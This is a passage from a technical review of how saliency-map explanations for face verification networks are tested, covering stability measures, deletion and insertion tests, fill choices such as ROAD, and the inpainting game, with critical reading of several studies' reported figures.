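Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure stability with a local Lipschitz constant. If $\Phi(x)$ is the map of photograph $x$, and $x'$ is an altered copy at most a distance $\epsilon$ away, then

$$L(x) = \max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon} \frac{\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

This is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the photograph. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

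$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map that any alteration within the radius $r$ can cause. Low values of both max-sensitivity and $L(x)$ indicate a stable map, and for the same radius, max-sensitivity is at most $L(x)$ times $r$.

Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant can come from different alterations. A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, brightening all of them by 0.01 moves the photograph a distance of 1.94, while brightening one pixel by 0.01 moves it 0.017. Suppose the map changes by 0.50 for the whole crop and by 0.05 for the single pixel. Max-sensitivity is then 0.50, from the whole crop. The Lipschitz constant comes from the single pixel, where the map changed 2.9 times as much as the photograph, compared with 0.26 times for the whole crop.

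Neither number is very informative on its own. Multiplying all map values by ten makes both numbers ten times worse, although the coloured picture looks the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no ideal value and only compare methods with one another. Yeh and colleagues add that a map that never changes has the best possible sensitivity, so a map that always marks the same spot in the centre of the face gets the best score here too.

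The Lipschitz constant can also be infinite. When CorrRISE uses new random masks, it gives a slightly different map even for an unaltered photograph. This difference remains as the alteration shrinks, so dividing it by the size of the alteration gives a ratio that grows without limit. Plain gradients have a similar problem in networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. A search over altered photographs will still return a finite figure, but one that depends on how long the search ran. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the map's values do.

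Both measures add up differences pixel by pixel, so they work better for noise than for movement. Viewers can't see a one-pixel shift in a photograph, but it changes the values along every edge, so it can count as a larger alteration than visible speckle.

### Fragility under tiny changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the nearby image that changed the saliency map most. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found a copy that looked almost identical. A ResNet classifier gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the copy, but the plain gradient maps of the two were very different. They could run this search on only a few photographs. On handwritten digits, where they tested more cases, small amounts of noise changed the maps from all the methods, and LIME was the most sensitive.

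A gradient map can change a lot even when the similarity score barely changes. Suppose the score depends on the brightness $x$ of one pixel as $s = 0.6 + 0.001\sin(1000x)$. The score always stays within 0.001 of 0.6, but its slope, which is what a gradient map displays, can go from 1 to −1 when $x$ changes by about 0.003, less than one grey level in an ordinary image file.

Other early work found the same weakness. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that an attacker can drastically change a map with imperceptible alterations that leave the prediction the same. Kindermans and colleagues had reported in 2017 that most saliency methods are sensitive even to simple transformations of the input. One such transformation adds a constant to every pixel and corrects the network's first layer to cancel it, so all later calculations stay the same. The plain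 gradient also stays the same, but a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value gives a different map. For example, if the gradient is 0.02 and a pixel's value rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its importance rises from 0.010 to 0.016.

Later work showed that averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, can remove much of this fragility. In the invented function above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would reduce the average slope to almost zero. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME, have a finite Lipschitz constant. The bound on this constant falls as the noise increases, rises with the steepness of the network, and does not depend on the number of pixels. The result applies to the exact average, so averaging 50 copies still adds sampling noise. In *Entropy-Regularized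 Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), a variant of integrated gradients scored better than its competitors on both the Lipschitz constant and max-sensitivity in six network architectures. For each network, the middle half of its scores did not overlap with the middle half of any competitor's scores.

Smoothing a map does not necessarily make it less accurate. Yeh and colleagues measured how well a map predicts the change in output when the input changes substantially, and found that moderate smoothing often improved these predictions while also lowering the map's sensitivity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the real conflict is between describing the network at exactly this photograph and describing its average behaviour over nearby photographs, which may differ. In the invented function, the slope is 1 at one brightness but zero on average. Someone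 who wants to know why two faces match will usually prefer the average.

### Why the decision has to survive

If an alteration turns an acceptance into a rejection, the two maps explain different outcomes, and a difference between them doesn't count against the method. A definition that Gawantka and colleagues quote from earlier work makes this exception for small changes that strongly affect the prediction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar turned it into a filter for classifiers. For an alteration $\tau$ and a classifier $f$, they compare the maps only for images in the set

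$$D_\tau = \{x : \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(\tau(x))\}$$

that is, images whose highest-scoring class stays the same. They report the share of images that pass as the retention rate. They note that an image can pass even if the classifier's confidence drops sharply.

This gap matters more in face verification because there are only two decisions. With a threshold of 0.40, a pair whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.45 is still accepted even though the score has halved, while a pair that falls from 0.405 to 0.395 is now rejected even though its score has barely changed. CorrRISE and Grad-CAM explain the score without using the threshold, so for them limiting the change in score matters more than requiring the same decision. FGGB uses the threshold in its calculation, so it needs both conditions.

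The filter most often removes pairs close to the threshold, which are the pairs an examiner is most likely to want explained. A tester should therefore report how many pairs were removed and how close they were to the threshold.

### Adapting the rule to two faces

The classifier rule has no second photograph and no similarity score. A tester can adapt it to a face pair as follows:

1. Start with aligned crops $A$ and $B$. Record their score $s$ and both saliency maps.
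2. Alter $A$ by a transformation $g$, such as a shift or compression, and leave $B$ as it is.
3. Compute the new score $s'$. Keep the pair only if $s$ and $s'$ lie on the same side of the threshold $t$ and $|s'-s|$ is within a tolerance fixed in advance.
4. Compute both maps again with the same settings.
5. If $g$ moved or rotated the face, apply the reverse movement to the new map of $A$. Ignore pixels that left the frame. Do not move the map of $B$.
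6. Compare the two maps of $A$, then the two maps of $B$, keeping similarity and dissimilarity maps apart.

In the terms of *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023), the map of $A$ in step 5 should be equivariant, meaning it moves with the face, and the map of $B$ should be invariant, meaning it stays where it is. The paper's definitions assume a finite group of transformations, each with an exact reverse. A quarter turn of a square crop can be reversed exactly, but a five-degree turn can't, because it blurs the pixels and cuts off the corners. To measure how much the warping alone changes the map, the tester can rotate the original map by five degrees, rotate it back, and compare the result with the original.

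It also matters whether the tester alters the photograph before or after alignment. Rotating the original photograph tests the whole system, including the alignment software, which will rotate the face back and leave only a small error. Rotating the aligned crop tests only the network and the saliency method, but with tilted faces that the network would rarely receive in use.

Reusing the seed does not eliminate CorrRISE's sampling noise in this test. The masks stay in place while the face moves, so step 5 shifts the random blobs in the second map away from those in the first. The tester needs to run several seeds for each photograph and compare the results with two runs on the unaltered pair.

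### An example with numbers

The invented pair from the opening section scores 0.62, above the threshold of 0.40, and covering the mouth lowers the score by 0.04. A tester sets the tolerance for score changes at 0.03, to exclude any alteration that lowers the score as much as covering the mouth does. The tester then tries four alterations of the probe.

| Alteration of the probe | New score | Change | Decision | Compare the maps? |
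|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed again | 0.61 | −0.01 | Accept | Yes |
| Shifted six pixels to the right | 0.60 | −0.02 | Accept | Yes |
| Strongly darkened | 0.48 | −0.14 | Accept | No |
| Sunglasses drawn over the eyes | 0.35 | −0.27 | Reject | No |

A rule that looked only at the decision would also have admitted the darkened probe.

For the shifted probe, suppose that the 100 pixels with the highest values form a 10 by 10 square, which covers columns 40 to 49 in the original map and 47 to 56 in the new one. Before the tester corrects for the shift, the squares share 30 of the 170 pixels they cover together, and this overlap of 0.18 would wrongly suggest a serious failure. When the tester moves the new map back six pixels, its square covers columns 41 to 50 and the overlap rises to 90/110, or 0.82. Two runs on the unaltered pair with different seeds overlap by 0.80, so the map of the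 probe is as stable as the sampling noise allows.

Suppose the old and new top-100 pixel sets for the reference image share only 70 pixels. Their overlap is 70/130, or 0.54, even though nobody altered this photograph. With enough repetitions to rule out chance, this would show that a small shift in one photograph changes the explanation of the other. A tester who compared only the altered image's maps would miss this effect.

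### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's Feature Attribution Stability Suite, published in April 2026, is the largest test of this kind described here. It covers object classifiers, not face models. It compares integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (which combines gradients with an approximation of Shapley values), Grad-CAM and LIME on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and one transformer (ViT-B/16). The test uses about 70,000 images from ImageNet, MS COCO and CIFAR-10, which are standard collections of photographs of objects and everyday scenes.

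They used five alterations, each at one strength: a rotation of 15 degrees, a sideways shift of 20 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, a 50 per cent increase in brightness, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and JPEG compression at quality 40. The score for a pair of maps is the unweighted average of structural similarity, rescaled rank correlation and top-100 overlap. The table shows their detailed scores averaged over the networks and datasets. Its last row shows the retention rates averaged in the same way, with entries below 0.1 per cent counted as zero.

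| | Rotation | Shift | Brightness | Noise | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Images retained | 49% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 56% | 1.0% |

Only rotation and noise left enough images for a meaningful comparison. For these two alterations, Grad-CAM scored highest and LIME lowest in all 24 combinations of alteration, network and dataset. The scores depended more on the explanation method than on the network.

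Two average retention rates in the main text need correcting. The first is the ImageNet average over all networks and alterations, given as 63.3 per cent. The detailed tables show that this is the average for rotation and noise alone, and that the average for all five alterations is about 25 per cent. Even if ImageNet had reached the highest rate reported anywhere for each alteration, its average would have been only 40.8 per cent. The second is the average for rotation, given as 30.9 per cent, which is too low. This figure results from entering zero for every network on ImageNet, where the true rates ran from 35.7 to 68.3 per cent.

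Other figures conflict. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that every condition kept at least 553 pairs, but a retention rate below 0.1 per cent leaves fewer than 40 of ImageNet's 40,000 images. They give Grad-CAM's average score on ImageNet as 0.722 in one place, but in another the lowest score among its four networks is 0.790. The low retention rates are also surprising, because moderate compression supposedly changed almost every prediction on ImageNet, while fairly heavy noise left about 70 per cent unchanged. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the effect of the shift to the black border, but the rotation also created black areas and left most predictions unchanged. A processing fault is a plausible alternative explanation, and it would make the shift, brightness and JPEG columns worthless.

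Grad-CAM would still lead without these problems, but part of its lead comes from how the suite measures stability. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar do not describe rotating or shifting the second map back before comparing it with the first. Rotating a photograph by 15 degrees moves a point that is 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels. This is less than the width of one cell in Grad-CAM's grid for the convolutional networks, but far more than the scale of the fine detail in an integrated gradients map. A method would therefore lose points even if its map followed the object perfectly. Misaligned maps, as well as real instability, may explain why scores are lower for rotation than for noise.

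Adding noise doesn't shift the image, so misalignment can't explain differences between the saliency maps, and Grad-CAM was still the most stable method. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute its stability to its coarse grid, which absorbs small disturbances. On ImageNet, its rescaled rank correlation was 0.97, but its top-100 overlap was only 0.31, which corresponds to about 48 shared pixels. For integrated gradients, the values were 0.60 and 0.06, and the 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2 before rescaling. Grad-CAM's stability is little evidence of its faithfulness, and on faces it does poorly when testers delete the pixels it marks.

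### What is known about faces

Studies of face maps touch on these alterations but do not carry out the full comparison. *Progress report on influencing factors and models*, from the European explainable face recognition project XAIface, lists occlusion, lighting, pose, resolution, noise and compression among the factors that affect recognition. A tester could use the alterations on this list and add alignment errors. For alignment errors, shifts of one or two pixels on a 112-pixel crop would be more realistic than the suite's 20-pixel shifts on a 224-pixel image, which are equivalent to 10 pixels on the smaller crop.

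Fu and Damer (2021), in *Explainability of the Implications of Supervised and Unsupervised Face Image Quality Estimations*, used automatic quality scores to select the best and worst 1,500 of 15,000 photographs of 500 people. They made a map for each selected photograph with ScoreCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM, and computed the average and standard deviation at every pixel for each group. The average maps of the two groups looked much alike, but the maps of bad photographs varied clearly more, especially near the left and right borders. Strong poses and covered faces were among the causes of high deviations. This suggests that maps of poor photographs need the most careful testing. However, each group contained many different people, and the maps explained single embeddings rather than pairs, so this variation does not measure how a map changes when one photograph gets worse.

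*Faces in Focus*, by Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues, examines different photographs of the same person. They averaged each person's maps over all pairs of that person's photographs, then blacked out the top 1 per cent of pixels at the same positions in every photograph. If those positions matter for recognising the person in general, accuracy should fall. Over seven networks, average accuracy fell from about 97 per cent to 77 per cent with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, but only to 96 per cent with CorrRISE. The effect varied greatly between networks. Accuracy with Grad-CAM++ fell to 55 per cent for a FaceNet model, whereas Grad-CAM's masks hardly affected some other networks even when they covered 5 per cent of the pixels.

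CorrRISE's weak result could mean that its maps are unstable across photographs, but the network may also have enough of the face left to make a match, or different photographs may match for different reasons. Borsukiewicz and colleagues didn't compare the individual maps, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

A change of pose is harder to test because warping a flat image is not enough to undo a turn of the head, which hides one cheek and brings part of the other side into view. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, which compares small patches of two faces, found that across poses as few as 20 per cent of patches had their best match at the same position in the other image. Comparing maps pixel by pixel would therefore be misleading even if both marked the same features. A tester would have to compare named regions, such as the nose or the visible eye.

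Claims that a method for explaining face verification is "stable" often rest on evidence other than tests with slightly altered photographs. Lu and colleagues call FGGB's dissimilarity maps more stable than those of competing methods, but support this with example pictures and tests that delete or restore pixels. Neither measures how the maps respond to repeated small alterations.

### When the map ought to change

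A saliency map should change if an alteration removes some of the evidence. When somebody puts on sunglasses, the network can no longer use the eyes, and a map that still marks them is wrong. Existing methods sometimes do respond correctly. *Found in Translation* (2025) shows two nearly identical photographs of one person, with the eyes closed in one of them. The map marks the eyes as dissimilar and the rest of the face as similar. In one of Lu and colleagues' CorrRISE examples, the dissimilarity map of a frontal face highlights the eye that is hidden in the other photograph, where the face is turned. These are selected examples, but both changes would have lowered the methods' stability scores.

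The filter removes many such cases, including the sunglasses in the example above, but not all of them, because a network can sometimes recognise a face without its usual evidence. *Discriminative Deep Feature Visualization for Explainable Face Recognition* (2023) describes a partly covered face that the network verified from the uncovered areas. Suppose a network can match another pair from either the eyes or the nose. The score is 0.62 with the whole face, 0.60 with only the eyes or only the nose covered, and 0.30 with both covered. Sunglasses lower the score by 0.02, so the pair passes a tolerance of 0.03. Covering the nose lowers the score by 0.02 without the sunglasses, but by 0.30 with them. A faithful map must therefore change a great deal, although the decision and the score have barely changed.

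The same can happen with compression if the network itself is unstable and relies on the eyes in one copy of a file and on the mouth in the other. According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whether an explanation should be steadier than the model it explains depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the network wants to see every influence, including the erratic ones, but someone trying to understand the subject matter, here the likeness of two faces, needs to see the features on which the network consistently relies, so the explanation may have to be steadier than the model.

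The tester can distinguish an unstable network from an unstable saliency method by covering the same regions in both copies of the photograph, as in the comparison of two retrained networks. If covering each region lowers the score by the same amount in both copies but the saliency maps differ, the saliency method is unstable.

Sunglasses are therefore most useful for testing whether a saliency map changes when it should. A tester can compress a photograph, which should leave the map the same, and then draw sunglasses on it, which should make the eyes much less important if the comparison between the two faces depended on them. A map that always highlights the same spot in the centre of the face would pass the compression test perfectly but fail the sunglasses test.

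## Changing the marked pixels to see whether the score moves

A saliency map can be perfectly stable and still mark pixels that the network ignores. To check for this, the tester removes the marked pixels from a photograph (deletion) or shows the network only those pixels (insertion), and sees how the decision changes. These are the most popular tests of faithfulness, but their results depend heavily on what replaces the missing pixels. Two benchmarks for faces avoid part of this problem by altering the photograph at a known position.

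### Deletion and insertion step by step

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion tests for object classifiers in 2018. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes deletion as setting the highest-ranked pixels to zero, and insertion as starting from a blurred copy of the image and restoring the original pixels in the same order. In both tests, the tester tracks the classifier's score for one class in one image.

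Lu and colleagues adapted the tests to face verification by following accuracy over a whole set of image pairs instead. Zhang and Günther use this version:

1. For each pair, compute the similarity map of the probe and rank its pixels from most to least important.
2. Remove the top 10 per cent of pixels from every probe. Leave the reference images whole.
3. Recompute the similarity scores, apply the original threshold, and record the percentage of pairs that the system gets right.
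4. Repeat with the top 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on, up to 100 per cent.
5. Plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

Insertion runs the other way, from an empty probe to a complete one. A good map should give a low area for deletion, because accuracy falls quickly, and a high area for insertion, because accuracy recovers quickly. If $a_j$ is the accuracy after step $j$, the usual trapezoid rule gives the area as

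$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_{j-1}+a_j}{2}$$

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, and the network starts at 100 per cent accuracy. With one map, accuracy falls to 80, then 60, then 50 per cent and stays there, which gives a deletion score of 56.5. With a worse map, accuracy is still 100 per cent after the first step, then falls ten points a step to 50, which gives a score of 67.5.

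Accuracy doesn't fall below 50 per cent because the system rejects every pair when the probe is empty, which is the correct decision for the impostor pairs. Even a perfect map therefore can't get a deletion score below 52.5 in this example, or an insertion score above 97.5. Lu and colleagues test similarity maps on genuine pairs alone, where accuracy can fall to zero, so their deletion score of 23.37 for CorrRISE on the standard LFW collection can't be compared with the scores in the fifties that Zhang and Günther report.

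The steps are also coarse. Ten per cent of a 112 by 112 pixel crop is 1,254 pixels, about as many as in a 35 by 35 square. The first step can remove an eye and its eyebrow together, so the change in score is weak evidence of which one the network used.

### The FAME comparison

Zhang and Günther used these tests in May 2026 to compare five methods, including their own, FAME. FAME starts from the probe and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the similarity score. In each step, the most influential pixel changes by one grey level and the others by proportionally less. After 500 steps, FAME takes the difference between the altered and the original photograph, converts it to grey and blurs it. The pixels that changed most count as the most important. Günther had earlier helped develop the procedure to fool networks.

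The comparison covers three networks and three photo collections. The networks have 18, 50 and 101 layers, and all were trained with AdaFace. AR Face has neutral portraits and photos of people in sunglasses or scarves, SCface has surveillance images taken at three distances, and CFP has frontal faces and profiles turned by more than 60 degrees. Grad-CAM-EW is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over the grid. The table gives deletion and insertion scores for the largest network, IResNet101, on AR Face and CFP.

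| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM-EW | CorrRISE | FGGB | FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50.64 / 50.60 | 50.60 / 52.91 | 50.60 / 50.00 | 50.60 / 53.63 | 50.60 / 54.06 |
| Sunglasses | 72.62 / 77.89 | 60.44 / 90.09 | 58.39 / 91.24 | 58.09 / 83.71 | 56.12 / 92.07 |
| Scarf | 69.48 / 80.50 | 59.12 / 90.80 | 55.52 / 93.43 | 58.17 / 86.61 | 55.13 / 93.43 |
| Frontal to frontal | 86.41 / 91.94 | 70.17 / 96.70 | 86.46 / 96.81 | 69.10 / 91.39 | 65.70 / 96.71 |
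| Frontal to profile | 74.91 / 85.21 | 59.26 / 94.36 | 56.31 / 96.07 | 58.66 / 90.85 | 55.82 / 96.24 |

On frontal-to-profile pairs, Grad-CAM is clearly the worst method. The network correctly classifies 99.86 per cent of these pairs from whole photographs. If half of the pairs are impostors, the best possible scores are therefore about 52.5 for deletion and 97.4 for insertion. CorrRISE and FAME come close to these limits.

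The ranking of CorrRISE and FAME is much less certain. Zhang and Günther report 700 pairs, so each curve is based on roughly 7,000 decisions, and FAME's 0.17-point lead in insertion amounts to about a dozen of them. CorrRISE's score would also vary a little with the random seed, and Zhang and Günther give no error margins.

Leaving out the neutral portraits, FAME had the best score outright in 31 of 42 comparisons across the three networks. However, FAME is Zhang and Günther's own method, and they compared it with their own version of FGGB and with CorrRISE using 500 masks. The number of masks probably matters little, since CorrRISE's deletion score on LFW improved only from 23.58 to 23.37 when Lu and colleagues doubled the masks from 500 to 1,000. At the greatest surveillance distance, CorrRISE had the best deletion score on all three networks, though all the scores there were close.

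Sunglasses and scarves make the test harder, because if a map marks the scarf, its top 10 per cent includes pixels that can't help to identify the wearer. FAME and CorrRISE did well here too. In an example with a scarf, FAME's similarity map marks the eyes and forehead, and its dissimilarity map marks the mouth in both photographs, although only one mouth is covered. Lu and colleagues show CorrRISE marking masks as dissimilar, and in one case also another person's face in front of the subject's. In one of their examples, the similarity map from a rival method, MinPlus, included the mask. Neither team measured how much of each similarity map fell on the covering, which would be a simple and more direct test.

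### Scores that say nothing or contradict each other

All 30 scores for the neutral portraits, across the three networks, lie between 50 and 55. On each network, four of the five methods got the same deletion score. This would happen if accuracy fell to 50 per cent as soon as the first pixels were removed, whichever they were. If so, by the trapezoid rule, the networks got only about 59 to 65 per cent of the pairs right with whole photographs, which is implausibly low for uncovered frontal faces. A threshold set far too high could explain both results, since the system would reject most genuine pairs from the start and the rest after any change.

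It can't explain CorrRISE's insertion score of exactly 50.00 on every network. The last insertion step restores the whole photograph, so any accuracy above 50 per cent should have raised the score. Zhang and Günther don't explain these figures, and the neutral scores are best ignored.

The frontal pairs show a different problem. CorrRISE has the worst deletion score on IResNet101, 86.46 against FAME's 65.70, but the best insertion score, 96.81 against 96.71. (Zhang and Günther write that FAME achieved the highest insertion scores on CFP, but CorrRISE was slightly ahead on frontal pairs with both larger networks.)

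The two scores can disagree because insertion tests which pixels are enough for a match, while deletion tests which pixels the match depends on. Suppose the network can match a pair from either the eyes or the nose. One map ranks the eyes first and the nose second, and another ranks the eyes first and the nose last. Under insertion, both maps produce a match as soon as the eyes appear. Under deletion, the first map causes a rejection after two regions are removed, but the second doesn't until the nose is removed at the end. This may explain why FAME and CorrRISE score differently on frontal faces, where the network has many features it could match from, but nearly the same on profiles, where it has fewer.

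Dissimilarity maps are even harder to test. Lu and colleagues evaluate them on impostor pairs, where removing the marked pixels should make the system accept two strangers as the same person. On LFW, FGGB had a deletion score of 44.99 and CorrRISE had 79.64, the worst of four methods. They explain that an impostor pair starts with a low similarity score, so covering parts of the images changes the score little and leaves CorrRISE with little to measure.

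But the test itself is doubtful, because Lu and colleagues describe masking all the images in the dataset, which suggests that both photographs in a pair lose pixels. The network may then give photographs of two different people a high similarity score only because they share the same black areas. CorrRISE never masks both images at once for this reason.

They also tried to improve CorrRISE's dissimilarity maps. For every mask, the revised method makes a second image by pasting the covered squares of face A into face B, then compares it with the original B. The score should drop most when the squares contain the parts of A that are least like B. This change lowered the deletion score from 79.64 to 63.65 and raised the insertion score from 90.23 to 93.60, the highest of all the methods. The similarity maps scored almost as well as before.

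### Which pixels a Grad-CAM cell depends on

Grad-CAM may perform poorly because it averages gradients over the grid, or because it assumes that each cell describes the pixels underneath it. Zhang and Günther tested the assumption with FAME. For each of the 49 cells in the last convolutional layer, they changed the photograph until that cell's output moved towards zero. The pixels that had to change were the ones the cell depended on. This revealed the displacement mentioned earlier, which affected IResNet50 and IResNet101 but hardly affected IResNet34.

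Grad-CAM-EW drops the averaging but still stretches the grid. On frontal-to-profile pairs with IResNet101, it improves on Grad-CAM's deletion score, from 74.91 to 59.26, and its insertion score, from 85.21 to 94.36, which suggests that averaging accounts for most of Grad-CAM's deficit. Displaced cells could explain part of the rest. Grad-CAM-EW's deletion score on these pairs trails FAME's by 0.44 points with 18 layers, 1.94 with 50 and 3.44 with 101, which is consistent with displacement growing with depth. On frontal pairs, however, the gap is 3.76, 3.45 and 4.47 points, so it does not rise steadily.

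### The trouble with blacked-out faces

Face networks learn from intact photographs, so when the score drops after a deletion, the tester can't be sure whether the network lost evidence or reacted to an unfamiliar kind of image. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 and proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester also removes the marked pixels from the training images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has been trained on images with gaps, a drop in its accuracy should reflect missing information.

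Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a flaw in this remedy. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and the tester blacks it out. The retrained network can classify the picture by the position of the black patch, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the map looks bad.

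Rong and colleagues tested how much such shapes reveal by training a network only on the masks made from saliency maps of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network named the right class almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the full pictures.

Their own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the shape of the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

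$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If a missing pixel's neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so the network can't detect the filled areas by their smoothness.

The fill strongly affected how consistently the test ranked eight saliency methods. A method that ranks pixels well should do well whether the tester removes the most or the least important pixels first. With a fixed colour as the fill and no retraining, the method rankings from these two orders had a correlation of 0.01. With ROAD's fill, the correlation was 0.58. ROAD's fill also made retraining almost unnecessary, since the method rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the order of removal. Skipping retraining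 cut the time to test one method from more than an hour to about 33 seconds.

Rong and colleagues tested ROAD on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of food, not on faces. On a face crop, its fill would replace a missing mouth with smooth skin. The result would look less unnatural than a face with a black patch, but it would still be unlike the faces the network has seen. ROAD could also underrate maps that mark scattered pixels. A single missing pixel is easy to restore from its neighbours, so removing it has no effect on the score even if the network relied on it.

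Blurring is a simpler alternative. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8 per cent of the pixels at a time with a heavily blurred version and argues that the resulting images stay closer to natural ones. Zhang and Günther object that blurring may not remove the information, because modern networks perform well on very blurred pictures.

Every fill seems to have one of these two faults. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared fills on an object classifier by how much information they removed and how unusual the resulting images were for the network. The fills that removed more information also made the images more unusual, and filling the gap with a generative inpainting model did not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues propose computing, for each network, a fill image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer.

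Picard and colleagues also found that the choice of fill changes which saliency method scores best under deletion. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best ranking is by $w_i x_i$. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average, so the best ranking is by $w_i$ alone. They prove that, for this model, RISE, occlusion and integrated gradients are the best methods with the zero fill, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are the best with the noise fill, but neither result establishes which explanation is true.

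Insertion rankings change less with the choice of fill, but this stability comes from a flaw in the test. Images that are highly unusual for the network contribute 80 per cent of the insertion score, so the test mainly rewards methods that quickly make the picture look normal again.

*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some tests resemble the method under test so closely that they measure the resemblance instead of faithfulness. This matters for CorrRISE, which makes its maps by covering squares of the face in black. Lu and colleagues tried masks with black squares, random values and Gaussian values, and chose black squares because they scored best, usually by less than a point or two. If their deletion test also paints pixels black, that choice may have tuned the method to the test. FAME makes its maps without covering any of the face, so its good scores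 are somewhat more convincing. However, it is unclear how Zhang and Günther's face test fills in removed pixels, because they follow Lu and colleagues' procedure but mention elsewhere that they use ROAD's insertion for faces.

The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that the ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion tests usually rank saliency methods differently. A tester can still measure how much of a score drop comes from damage to the picture by removing the same number of pixels at random. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses this random removal as a lower bound for every method, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses random deletions of equal size in a similar way.

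Tests on faces need two baselines, random pixels and a fixed spot in the centre of the crop. The central spot would probably get a good deletion score even though it is chosen without using the network. Neither Zhang and Günther nor Lu and colleagues report scores for either baseline.

### The inpainting game

Williford and colleagues avoid blank areas. In their inpainting game, an image-generating program repaints one region of a face, such as the nose, convincingly enough that the network classifies the result as a different person.

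They started with 561 photographs of 95 people and repainted each one in eight regions: the cheeks and jaw, the mouth, the nose, the left eye, the right eye, the eyebrows, and the left and right halves of the face. This produced 4,488 altered photographs, from which they formed 3,648 triplets of a probe, a mate and an altered nonmate. The game then runs as follows:

1. Give the saliency method a probe, another photograph of the same person (the mate), and a copy of the mate with a repainted nose (the nonmate).
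2. Ask for a map of the regions that make the probe more similar to the mate than to the nonmate.
3. Select every pixel above a cut-off, and replace it with the same pixel from a copy of the probe that also has a repainted nose. The saliency method never sees this copy.
4. Check whether the network now matches the blended face with the nonmate.
5. Lower the cut-off and repeat.

A map does well if the blended face changes identity before the map has marked many pixels outside the repainted region. The false alarm rate is the share of outside pixels that the map marks. Williford and colleagues don't measure how much of the nose the map covers, because not all of the nose's pixels affect the network's output equally, and a method should not be penalized for leaving out the unimportant ones.

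They entered two new methods. DISE, like RISE, covers small parts of the probe and records the effect, but it places its masks mostly where an earlier map shows strong influence. Subtree EBP finds the units inside the network that most affect the comparison between mate and nonmate, traces each one back to the pixels that excite it, and adds up the results. The table shows the share of triplets in which the blended face changed identity.

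| | False alarm rate | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | LightCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 1% | 0.438 | 0.443 | 0.202 |
| Subtree EBP | 1% | 0.274 | 0.285 | 0.250 |
| DISE | 5% | 0.816 | 0.761 | 0.587 |
| Subtree EBP | 5% | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.643 |

No single method is best on all three networks. DISE scores highest on the two deeper ones, and subtree EBP scores highest on the shallower LightCNN. Three older versions of EBP, which trace influence back from the embedding, scored only 0.132 to 0.167 on ResNet-101 at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

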